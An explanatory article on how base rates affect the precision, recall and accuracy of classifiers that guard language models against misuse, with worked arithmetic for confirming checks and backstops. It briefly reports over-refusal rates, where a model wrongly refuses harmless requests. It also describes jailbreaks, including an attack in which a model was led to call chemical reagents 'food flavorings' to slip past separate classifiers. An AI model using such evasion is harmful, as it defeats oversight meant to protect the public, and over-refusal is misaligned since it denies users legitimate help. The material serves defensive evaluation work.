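# Precision, recall and base rates for secondary classifiers in layered defences against misuse

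## Layered defences and the measures of a classifier

Companies that offer large language models to the public try to stop people from using them for serious harm, such as building biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. They do this partly with classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that check whether a request to the model, or the model's answer, looks harmful. A classifier can mistakenly let a harmful request through or stop a harmless one. Precision, recall and a few related measures, which are also used for spam filters and medical tests, describe how often each mistake happens.

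A classifier that guards a language model rarely works alone. The model may refuse a malicious request, another classifier may catch it, or the company may find it in its logs a day later and close the account. A secondary classifier is one that a company adds to a system that already has some defence. How good it has to be, and at what, depends on the other defences and on the base rate, which is the share of requests reaching it that are malicious.

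### The layers a request can meet

The first layer is the model's own training. Before release, developers train the model further on chosen material so that it declines dangerous requests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, this fine-tuning usually includes sample refusals for the model to imitate and reinforcement learning from ratings that people or other AI systems give its answers. Refusals have become fairly robust. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But training also produces needless refusals. In the biology tests of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe prompts and wrongly refused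 2.2% of the benign ones.

Layered defences place separate classifiers around the model. One can read the request before the model answers it, and another can read the answer before the user does. An output classifier can also check an answer while the model is still writing it, and cut it off partway. The paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls such monitors standard for frontier models. Some are general language models prompted to judge whether a text is harmful. Others are trained for the job, such as Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters.

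Classifiers that read the request and the answer separately can miss attacks that are visible only when the two are read together. In a post on its Constitutional Classifiers++ system, Anthropic describes attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless on its own. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request.

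Probes are small classifiers that do a similar job using the protected model's activations instead of the text. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it processes a request. The model computes them anyway, so a probe needs very little extra computation and adds almost no delay. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers generally have to retrain a probe for each new version of the model, and it may do poorly on inputs unlike its training examples. OpenAI added probes against cyber abuse, under the name "activation classifiers", with GPT-5.6.

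Offline monitoring, unlike the defences described so far, happens after the exchange, when automated tools or staff go through stored logs. It can turn up patterns that no single request reveals, and it shows developers which kinds of misuse their live classifiers miss. Human reviewers are probably better than software at judging ambiguous cases, but they are slow. Many users would also rather that nobody kept their conversations.

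The remaining controls apply to accounts. A company can verify who its users are, keep its most capable models for vetted customers, or give security researchers a version with fewer restrictions. It can also penalise users, and *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview for the research organisation GovAI, describes the usual escalation. If an input filter keeps blocking someone's requests, the company may mark that user as high-risk, then warn them, temporarily reduce their access or ban them. Account controls can also change the layers before them. For accounts it rates as higher risk, OpenAI makes the model itself refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests.

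### Defence in depth

Security engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. The term is older than language models, and the entry for *defense-in-depth* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers people and operations as well as technology. For AI systems, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explains it as using several safeguards in sequence, so that when one fails another may still hold. The report compares the safeguards to a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Every slice has holes, and an attack gets through only if it finds a hole in each one.

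Developers layer defences because no single defence stops every attack. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), text filters often fail against disguised or indirect phrasing, so they should not be used alone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) similarly argues that each of the company's safeguards is imperfect, but that together they make the model very hard to misuse. Testing is needed to determine how hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers increasingly deploy layered systems, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

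How much a classifier adds depends largely on whether it fails on the same inputs as the model behind it. If the same odd phrasing fools both, the classifier adds little, however well it does when tested alone. OpenAI tries to prevent this by training Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers and offline tools, which the system card says is done "to decorrelate our safeguards".

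The harm a classifier's mistakes do also depends on its position in the stack. When a classifier is the sole gate, its decision alone determines whether a request gets an answer, so each false alarm turns away a legitimate user and each miss lets a harmful answer out. An additional check shares the decision with other layers, so its mistakes may do much less harm. In Anthropic's newer system, for instance, a classifier that uses little compute passes whatever it flags to a stronger one instead of refusing, so more false alarms are acceptable. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) similarly suggests using classifiers to trigger closer scrutiny rather than as yes-or-no filters, after an experiment in which OpenAI's moderation classifier significantly raised refusals on XSTest, a test of excessive caution.

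Other layers can catch misuse that a second classifier misses, but they cannot undo its false alarms if it can block requests by itself. Each false alarm then denies a legitimate user an answer, no matter how many other layers there are.

### Four outcomes

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are malicious, and the first layer is a classifier that flags 90% of the malicious requests and 1% of the benign ones. These numbers are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Every request then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is malicious and whether it is flagged.

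| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Benign | 9,999 (false positives) | 989,901 (true negatives) | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

"Positive" means only that the classifier flagged the request. "True" and "false" mean that the classifier was right or wrong, so a false negative is a miss and a false positive is a false alarm. The standard measures are all simple fractions of the counts in the four cells, abbreviated TP, FN, FP and TN.

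| Measure | What it gives | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all requests that are malicious | (TP + FN) / all | 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01% |
| Recall | share of malicious requests that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False positive rate | share of benign requests that the classifier flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 9,999 / 999,900 = 1% |
| Precision | share of flagged requests that are malicious | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 10,089 ≈ 0.9% |
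| Accuracy | share of all requests that the classifier labels correctly | (TP + TN) / all | 989,991 / 1,000,000 ≈ 99.0% |
| Flag rate | share of all requests that the classifier flags | (TP + FP) / all | 10,089 / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.0% |

The fractions differ mainly in their denominators. Recall uses only the top row of the four-cell table, so it ignores benign traffic. The false positive rate uses only the row below. Precision uses the "flagged" column, which includes cells from both rows. People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which is one minus precision. In the example, the false positive rate is 1%, but more than 99% of the flags are wrong.

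The terms vary by field and company. Medical researchers say "sensitivity" for recall, and many machine-learning papers say "true positive rate". The refusal rate that Anthropic reports on harmless queries is a false positive rate. OpenAI publishes the complement, the share of benign prompts that the model does not refuse, so its score of 0.978 for Astra in biology corresponds to a false positive rate of 2.2% on those test prompts.

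All of these measures except the flag rate also assume that someone can tell which requests are malicious, which is often a judgement call. In a post on its safeguards against cyber misuse, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories instead of two: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Writing an exploit, for example, is routine work both for criminal hackers and for penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems. The difference lies in who is asking and with what authority, and the text of the request may contain neither. If the line between malicious and benign moves, the base rate, recall, false positive rate, precision and accuracy can all change, even though the classifier still flags exactly the same requests.

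### Scores and thresholds

Most classifiers give each request a score rather than a yes or no, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system flags the request. Here are eight requests with their scores, all invented.

| Request | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write ransomware to lock a hospital's files | malicious | 0.97 |
| Turn this router flaw into a working attack | malicious | 0.85 |
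| Check my own firm's login page for weak passwords | benign | 0.75 |
| Get me into my ex-partner's email | malicious | 0.55 |
| Find the bug that crashes my file parser | benign | 0.40 |
| What do antivirus programs tend to overlook? | malicious | 0.30 |
| Explain how a well-known old software flaw worked | benign | 0.20 |
| Translate this function into Rust | benign | 0.05 |

The classifier does a decent job of ranking them, but the two groups overlap, and no threshold separates them cleanly.

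| Threshold | Malicious flagged | Benign flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 100% | 50% |

With any set of scores, lowering the threshold can raise recall and the false positive rate but can't reduce either, because the system still flags at 0.25 everything it flagged at 0.80. To catch the question about antivirus programs, this classifier must also stop the person with the crashing parser. Only a better classifier, one that scores the antivirus question above the parser request, can avoid that. Some developers openly accept this trade-off. Anthropic, for example, set the classifiers of its model Claude Fable 5 to block many requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones.

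A recall figure means little without the false positive rate, because a classifier that flags everything has 100% recall. Researchers therefore often fix one of the two rates and compare classifiers on the other. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many harmful requests it caught.

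The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is another common summary, and it does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious request scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. In the small table above, the malicious request scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.81. The AUROC is a fair measure of ranking, but it can overstate how well a classifier performs when false alarms must be rare. On harmful requests in indirect wording, Karne found an AUROC of 0.96 for WildGuard, an open classifier. At the threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts, WildGuard caught only 54% of those harmful requests.

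Even recall at a fixed false positive rate measures the classifier as if it were the only defence. As Karne points out, catching a request adds nothing if the model would have refused it anyway. If that were true of all 90 malicious requests the classifier caught in the running example, its recall would still be 90%, but it would have prevented no harmful answers. Similarly, the false positive rate is 1% whether the 9,999 false alarms annoy 9,999 users or are only passed to another classifier to clear.

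## How the base rate decides between precision and accuracy

Recall depends only on harmful requests and the false positive rate only on benign ones, so neither changes when the base rate does. Precision and accuracy depend on both, so they do change. The same classifier can therefore have a precision of 99% on a test set and below 1% on live traffic, without getting any worse at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

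### From recall and false positive rate to precision

Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. For a request picked at random, the chance that it is malicious and that the classifier flags it is πr. The chance that it is benign and that the classifier flags it anyway is (1 − π)f. Precision is πr divided by the sum of the two:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of a flag given a malicious request (the recall) into the probability of a malicious request given a flag (the precision). In the running example, πr is 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009, and (1 − π)f is 0.9999 × 0.01 = 0.009999. Precision is 0.00009 / 0.010089, or 0.9%, which matches the earlier calculation from counts.

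The same formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of malicious requests for each benign one:

odds after a flag = odds before × r/f

Before a flag, the odds that a request is malicious are π / (1 − π), or 1 to 9,999 in the example. The likelihood ratio, r/f, is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, so the classifier is 90 times as likely to flag a malicious request as a benign one. A flag multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 111. The flag is strong evidence, but the request is still probably harmless because the odds started so low.

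For at least half the flags to be right, the odds that a flagged request is misuse must be at least 1 to 1, so r/f must be at least (1 − π)/π. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the minimum ratio is 9,999. With 90% recall, the classifier could flag no more than about 1 benign request in 11,000. For 90% precision, the limit is about 1 in 100,000.

Raising recall hardly improves precision. If the classifier in the example caught every malicious request, its precision would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise it to 8.3%. The blog post *The Base Rate Fallacy Revisited* describes a classifier of web addresses with an AUROC of 0.987, which catches 99% of malicious addresses at a 10% false positive rate. If one address in a million is malicious, its precision is about 0.001%. The post first suggests raising recall above 99.9999%, but even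 perfect recall would leave precision at about 0.001%. It later suggests pushing the false positive rate towards zero, which is the right remedy.

### Accuracy and the classifier that never flags

Accuracy has a similar formula:

accuracy = πr + (1 − π)(1 − f)

Accuracy is the average of the share of malicious requests a classifier catches (its recall) and the share of benign requests it correctly allows, weighted by how common each kind of request is. If 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, recall gets a weight of 0.0001. The classifier in the running example has an accuracy of 98.999%. If it missed every attack and still flagged 1% of benign requests, its accuracy would be 98.990%.

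A program that never flags anything is more accurate than either. It is right about all 999,900 benign requests and wrong about the 100 malicious ones, so it is useless despite being 99.99% accurate. Geer and Roytman give a similar example in a 2018 column for the computing association USENIX. If one machine in a hundred is infected, someone who always guesses that a machine is clean is right 99% of the time.

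A classifier is more accurate than never flagging exactly when its precision is above 50%. Switching the classifier off turns its true positives into errors and its false positives into correct labels, so it improves accuracy only if it has more true positives than false positives. The next table varies the base rate while keeping recall at 90% and the false positive rate at 1%.

| Base rate | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging | False alarms per attack caught |
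|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 94.5% | 50% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 90.9% | 98.1% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 47.6% | 98.9% | 99% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 11 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 99.0% | 99.99% | 111 |

As the base rate falls, accuracy rises while precision collapses. At low base rates, accuracy is almost exactly one minus the false positive rate, so it provides no information beyond that rate and almost none about how many attacks the classifier catches.

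Accuracy is informative when the two classes are of similar size and the two kinds of error do about the same harm. Both conditions might hold when a classifier sorts suspicious requests, half of them malicious, into two queues for human reviewers, if a request in the wrong queue wastes a few minutes either way. Similar class sizes alone are not enough. On a test with 100 malicious and 100 benign requests, a classifier that only misses ten attacks and one that only raises ten false alarms are both 95% accurate, though the first may have let through instructions for a weapon.

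Some researchers instead report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and one minus the false positive rate. A classifier that never flags anything scores 50% at any base rate, so balanced accuracy can expose this failure. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a paper on a small language model for cybersecurity work, reports a test in which the model's fast classifier labelled all 1,000 emails safe, though some were phishing, and had a balanced accuracy of 50.0%. But balanced accuracy ignores the base rate, so the classifier in the table would score 94.5% in every row, including the one where 99% of its flags are wrong.

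### A 2026 result at a lower base rate

The same paper shows how much a test set can inflate precision. Mayoral-Vilches tested a two-stage system on WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak-style prompts. A fast classifier scores every request, and a slower one decides the uncertain cases, about a third of the total. On 2,000 harmful and 210 benign requests, the system had a recall of 0.944, a false positive rate of 0.148 and a precision of 0.984.

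More than 90% of those requests were harmful, so a program that flagged everything would have had a precision of 0.905. The system's likelihood ratio is 0.944 / 0.148, or about 6.4, so a flag raises the odds that a request is harmful from 9.5 to 1, the ratio in the test set, to 61 to 1.

If 1 request in 10,000 is malicious and both rates stay the same, a flag raises the odds that a request is malicious from 1:9,999 to about 1:1,570, and precision is about 0.06%. In a million requests, the system would catch 94 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 148,000 benign ones.

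This calculation does not predict the deployed system's precision, because the benign prompts in the test have the form of jailbreaks and ordinary requests would presumably set off far fewer false alarms. If the false positive rate on ordinary traffic were a hundred times lower, at 0.148%, precision at the same base rate would be about 6%, which is much better but still far below 98.4%.

A test set full of attacks also makes differences in precision between classifiers look small. Used alone at one of its thresholds, the fast classifier had a recall of 0.889 and a false positive rate of 0.067. This gives a precision of 99.2% on the test set, less than one percentage point above that of the two-stage system. At 1 malicious request in 10,000, its precision would be 0.13%, about twice that of the two-stage system, and it would flag 67,000 benign requests per million requests, compared with 148,000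 for the two-stage system.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors meant to catch AI agents that follow instructions planted by an attacker, for instance in an email the agent reads. Where a test set contained both normal and anomalous examples, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of it, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share. The researchers then ran their own detectors at lower attack rates. When 2% of sessions were attacks, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

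### Origins in intrusion detection

The argument came into computer security through software that watches networks for break-ins. Axelsson made it in a 1999 conference paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and in a fuller 2000 journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is judging a positive result by the quality of the test while forgetting how rare the condition is. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

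Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. It logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Under these assumptions, the base rate is 0.002%. One security officer, who has other duties, investigates the alarms. If the detector caught every intrusion and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms would be genuine. With a recall of 70%, 58% would be. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which sounds excellent, the share of genuine alarms would be about 2% even with perfect recall.

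Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than the ability to recognise intrusions, limits such a detector. Several detectors with published results had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high for this scenario, although the best came close to the required rate.

Axelsson's standard, that roughly half the alarms should be genuine, is based on how people respond to false alarms. Nobody had run experiments with security officers, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. The same reasoning applies to AI misuse when people review the flags. If a classifier blocks requests automatically, there is no reviewer to lose trust in it, and its false positives affect the legitimate users it turns away. The number of those users depends on the false positive rate and the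 volume of traffic. Turning them away can still be justified at a precision of 0.9% if the misuse that would otherwise get through is harmful enough.

The base rate also depends on the unit counted. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016), in *A Survey on Security Metrics*, warn that comparisons of intrusion detectors can go wrong if one detector counts packets (the small units in which networks send data) and another counts flows of packets. A chatbot's operator could count requests, conversations or accounts, and each would give a different base rate.

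Two decades after Axelsson, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the false alarm rate had fallen at most about tenfold, while data volumes had grown by more than that. Erbacher's example is a campus network that received 2.5 terabytes of traffic a day in 2011, or about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of those packets, close to the best published figures, would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can examine about 12 alerts an hour, so the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift.

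The calculation treats each packet as a separate alarm, so it overstates the problem. Erbacher accepts that counting whole sessions would lower the number of alarms, and suggests that software could merge duplicate alerts. Even so, the total would have to fall by several orders of magnitude before a normal team could handle the alarms.

Erbacher also calls accuracy "completely irrelevant" in cybersecurity, because it counts correctly ignoring a harmless packet the same as catching an attack, though the first is worth nothing to the defender and the second may save millions of dollars. "Completely irrelevant" goes slightly too far, since accuracy on a balanced test set still distinguishes a decent detector from random guessing. But the two outcomes differ in value at every base rate, so balancing the test set does not answer Erbacher's objection.

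Erbacher's review of published papers found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. Some mean the false positive rate, others mean the share of flags that are wrong, and a few mean the share of attacks that the detector misses. A reader who wants to recompute precision for another base rate must first find out which quantity the paper reports.

### ROC and precision-recall curves

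The choice of graph can hide or reveal the same problem. Across all thresholds, a ROC curve plots a classifier's recall against its false positive rate, while a precision-recall curve plots its precision against its recall.

*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) explains why the base rate changes a precision-recall curve but not a ROC curve. Each axis of a ROC curve is a ratio within a single class. If a tester adds more benign requests of the same kind, false positives and true negatives grow in proportion, so the curve stays the same apart from chance variation. Precision is calculated from counts in both classes, so at any given recall it falls as benign requests become more common.

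The table below shows three thresholds for an invented classifier. The first two columns give its points on the ROC curve and are the same at both base rates.

| False positive rate | Recall | Precision at a 50% base rate | Precision at a 0.01% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50% | 99.98% | 33% |
| 1% | 90% | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 99% | 90.8% | 0.1% |

On the ROC curve, the middle threshold looks excellent because it is close to the top left corner, where a perfect classifier would be. But at a base rate of 0.01%, only the first threshold gives a precision that a team of reviewers could work with, and it is so near the left edge that a reader would hardly see it. Axelsson had the same problem when plotting intrusion detectors, and had to cut off the horizontal axis at a false positive rate of 0.01% to show the best of them.

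Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue for precision-recall curves because a ROC plot can mislead readers about how reliable a classifier is when one class is far larger than the other. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) also prefers the precision-recall curve when flags go straight to a person with limited time to deal with them.

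*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) accepts that precision-recall curves may better reflect the aims of a deployment, but argues that this does not always make the area under them (AUPRC) a better measure than the AUROC when one class is rare. Which area ranks two models more usefully depends on which improvements matter in the application. The choice matters less for a deployed classifier, because both areas average over thresholds that the developer will never use.

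A precision-recall curve also reflects the base rate of the test set, which may be very different from that of live traffic. In the WildJailbreak test, 90% of the prompts were harmful, so the curve for any classifier better than chance could never fall far below 90% precision. The curve is useful only if the test set has a realistic mix of harmful and harmless prompts or if someone recalculates precision for such a mix.

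### Reporting precision over a range of base rates

That recalculation needs a base rate, and developers rarely know theirs. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes reporting precision for a plausible range of base rates instead of a single one. The paper is about fraud in which a caller uses AI to imitate someone's face or voice, but its worked example has the same rates as the running example here. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of legitimate calls has a precision of 47.6% if 1 call in 100 is an attack, 8.3% at 1 in 1,000 and 0.9% at 1 in 10,000. If the defence still stops 90% of attacks but interferes with only 0.1% of legitimate calls, its precision at 1 in 1,000 is 47.4%, so a tenfold cut in false alarms almost exactly offsets attacks being ten times rarer.

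Ho and colleagues add that evaluators should report precision separately for groups with different base rates, such as different kinds of requested action. Defenders can also raise the base rate by choosing where to check, for instance only before large money transfers. Geer and Roytman get a similar effect from an automated first test that discards obviously benign events, which leaves a more even mix of benign and malicious events for the second test.

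*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) proposed plotting precision against the base rate, with one curve for each threshold. Its example is a hypothetical classifier with 60% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. At a base rate of 1 attack in 10,000, this classifier would have a precision of 5.7%, six times that of the running example, but it would miss four times as many attacks.

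Another approach includes the base rate in a single score. The survey by Pendleton and colleagues describes one called intrusion detection capability, which uses information theory to measure the fraction by which the detector's output reduces uncertainty about whether an event is an attack. In the running example the score is about 37%, compared with 72% if half the requests were malicious. Precision falls much further over the same range, from 98.9% to 0.9%, so a score of 37% gives little idea of how many flags will be wrong. A short table of precision at several base rates is easier to act on.

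All these calculations assume that recall and the false positive rate stay fixed while the base rate changes. This holds only if live requests are of the same kinds as those in the test and differ only in their proportions. When Abbasi and colleagues kept the attack rate at 2% and varied only the share of benign sessions that were hard to tell from attacks, their detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

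Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found a similar problem in detectors that use a model's internal signals to identify jailbreaks. They set the threshold of one detector, MTK, to flag 5% of the benign prompts in a curated collection. On Llama 2, the same threshold flagged 23.6% of benign prompts in one collection from real users and 20.0% in another. When attacks are rare, a false positive rate four to five times as high cuts precision to about a quarter or a fifth of its previous value, whatever the exact base rate. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the false positive rate on traffic like that of the deployment, and keeping AUROC as a secondary measure of ranking.

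## Confirming flags and catching misses

A second classifier usually examines traffic that another layer has already sorted. Its base rate is therefore the share of malicious requests in the traffic it receives, which can be far higher or far lower than the share in all traffic.

A "secondary classifier" can be either a confirming check or a backstop. A confirming check examines only the requests that the first layer flagged and can clear them, so the system blocks a request only if both layers flag it. A backstop examines the requests that the first layer let through and can block them, so the system blocks a request if either layer flags it. In the running example, the base rate is nearly 900 times as high for the confirming check as for the backstop.

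### Enriched and depleted traffic

The first layer in the example has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and it splits the million requests as follows.

| | Requests | Malicious | Base rate | Compared with all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) | |
| Flagged | 10,089 | 90 | 1 in 112 (0.89%) | 89 times as high |
| Passed | 989,911 | 10 | 1 in 99,000 (0.001%) | about a tenth |

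A flag multiplies the odds that a request is malicious by r/f, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − f), the share of malicious requests the first layer misses divided by the share of benign requests it passes. In the example, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1. The first layer therefore raises the share of attacks in the flagged traffic and lowers it in the rest.

A better first layer makes a backstop's task harder because attacks are rarer among the requests that remain. If the first layer had 99% recall at the same false positive rate, it would leave one attack among about 990,000 requests.

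### The both-flag and either-flags rules

Let r₁ and f₁ be the recall and false positive rate of the first layer, and r₂ and f₂ those of the second classifier. Suppose that their errors are independent, meaning that among malicious requests, and likewise among benign ones, a flag from one classifier makes a flag from the other neither more nor less likely. Under the both-flag rule, the rates multiply:

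recall = r₁r₂

false positive rate = f₁f₂

Under the either-flags rule, the second classifier adds its share of whatever the first layer passed:

recall = r₁ + (1 − r₁)r₂

false positive rate = f₁ + (1 − f₁)f₂

The both-flag rule lowers both rates and the either-flags rule raises both. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive the same formulas for pairs of medical tests. In medicine, the either-flags rule is also called "believe the positive" and the both-flag rule "believe the negative", because one negative result is enough to clear a patient.

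The formulas also work without independence if r₂ and f₂ are the second classifier's rates on the traffic it receives. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write the false positive rates of both rules this way in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. In the calculations below, a confirming check with 95% recall flags 95% of the malicious requests that the first layer flagged. Its recall on all malicious requests might be quite different.

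*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* cites two limits that standalone results set on the combined accuracy of any pair of tests. Recall under the both-flag rule is at least r₁ + r₂ − 1, and the false positive rate under the either-flags rule is at most f₁ + f₂. If the standalone recalls are 90% and 95%, total recall with a confirming check is therefore at least 85%. If both false positive rates are 1%, the total rate with a backstop is at most 2%.

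A second classifier's benefits are much harder to predict from its standalone figures than the harm it can do, because the benefits depend on how far its errors overlap with the first layer's. That confirming check could remove all of the first layer's false alarms or none of them, and a backstop with 90% standalone recall could catch all ten of the missed attacks or none.

The rule also has to fit the classifier's position. *Deletion Is Not Substitution (2026)* describes SafeHarness, a defence that sends an input to a language model only if the input matches a fixed text pattern. SafeHarness then flags the input if either the pattern matches or the model flags it. Every input the model checks has already matched the pattern, so the model's verdict can't change whether the input is flagged, though the model also rewrites the text, which may help in another way. Zhang and colleagues found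 a related mistake in an earlier version of their own work. It had combined the small workload of checking only flagged requests with the detections of the either-flags rule, and no single system has both.

### Confirming flags

Suppose the company in the example adds a confirming check with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. On average, the check keeps 85.5 of the 90 malicious requests that the first layer flagged and about 100 of the 9,999 benign ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to 46%, and total recall falls from 90% to 85.5%.

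Precision rises so much because the second flag multiplies the odds that a request is malicious by 95 (0.95/0.01 in the odds formula). Those odds are 1 to 111 after the first flag and almost even after the second. A single classifier would need a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 to match the pair's precision at the same recall.

The check clears 9,899 false alarms, but it also releases 4.5 attacks that the first layer had caught. That is about 2,200 false alarms cleared for each attack released.

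A confirming check is also cheap, because it runs on only about 1% of the traffic. Böttcher and colleagues point out that testing in sequence gives the same error rates as running both tests on everyone, with fewer tests. In the example, a second classifier that cost 100 times as much per request as the first would only double the total cost.

In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute screens everything, and one that uses more examines what the first flagged. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on detecting objects in images, where a low-compute layer quickly rejected most negative examples. Medicine has a similar practice. According to *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tests for neglected tropical diseases, serial testing for HIV and other conditions typically starts with a highly sensitive test and uses a highly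 specific one to confirm the positives.

The order matters because later stages of a cascade cannot recover an attack that the first stage passes. *WebOverlay (2026)*, a paper on detecting overlays on web pages, reports a cascade that failed for this reason. Its lightweight first stage ranked pages poorly. To keep every true overlay, it had to forward 98.9% of the 2,364 pages, and halving the forwarded traffic lost about a third of the overlays. The paper recommends running the better model on every page instead.

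The first stage of a cascade therefore needs high recall, even if that means more false alarms. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on Anthropic's newer system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set one cascade's first-stage threshold to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data.

But a looser first stage requires a more accurate second stage. Suppose the company lowers the first layer's threshold until it has 99% recall and a 10% false positive rate, like the invented classifier in the ROC example. The flagged traffic now contains 99 attacks among about 100,000 requests, a base rate of 0.1% instead of 0.89%. If the confirming check keeps its 95% recall and 1% false positive rate on this traffic, total recall rises to 94%, but precision drops from 46% to 8.6%. To restore precision to 46%, the check would need a false positive rate of about 0.11% with no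 loss of recall. A stricter threshold would probably lower recall, so the check has to be better at separating malicious requests from benign ones.

*Agentic Security (2026)*, a review of AI tools for penetration testing, gives an example with a much higher base rate. If 5% of candidate findings are real, a first stage with 90% recall and a 30% false positive rate has a precision of 14%. Adding a judge with 85% recall and a 10% false positive rate raises precision to 57% but lowers total recall to 76.5%. This loss is larger than in the running example because the judge misses a larger share of the true positives it receives. The calculation assumes independent errors, and the review warns that two prompts to the same underlying model are "one detector with extra latency".

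### Catching misses

A backstop in the running example has to find 10 malicious requests among 989,911. With 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, it catches 9 of them and flags about 9,900 additional benign requests. A stricter threshold might give it 50% recall and a 0.01% false positive rate.

| Backstop | More attacks caught | More benign requests flagged | False alarms per catch | Total recall | Total false positive rate |
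|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 1% false positive rate | 9 | 9,899 | 1,100 | 99% | 1.99% |
| 50% recall, 0.01% false positive rate | 5 | 99 | 20 | 95% | 1.01% |

Whether an average of 1,100 false alarms per catch is acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The last few catches add more false alarms than that average. Going from the strict setting to the loose one catches 4 more attacks and flags 9,800 more benign requests, or 2,450 per additional attack.

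A classifier can be good enough to confirm flags but far too weak to serve as a backstop that catches misses. A confirming check with 95% recall can wrongly flag about 1 in 117 of the benign requests it examines and still be right in half of its flags. To reach the same precision, a backstop with 90% recall can wrongly flag only about 1 in 110,000. A backstop that can block requests therefore needs a very low false positive rate, even if this lowers its recall considerably. The strict setting in the table loses almost half of the possible catches but removes 99% of the added false alarms.

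The either-flags rule extends to any number of layers. If errors are independent, the share of attacks that get through is the product of the layers' miss rates, while each layer adds some false alarms. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, work through an example with invented rates. The model refuses 60% of direct prompt injections (instructions a user writes to override the developer's), an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, get through. Together, the classifier and the filter also block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

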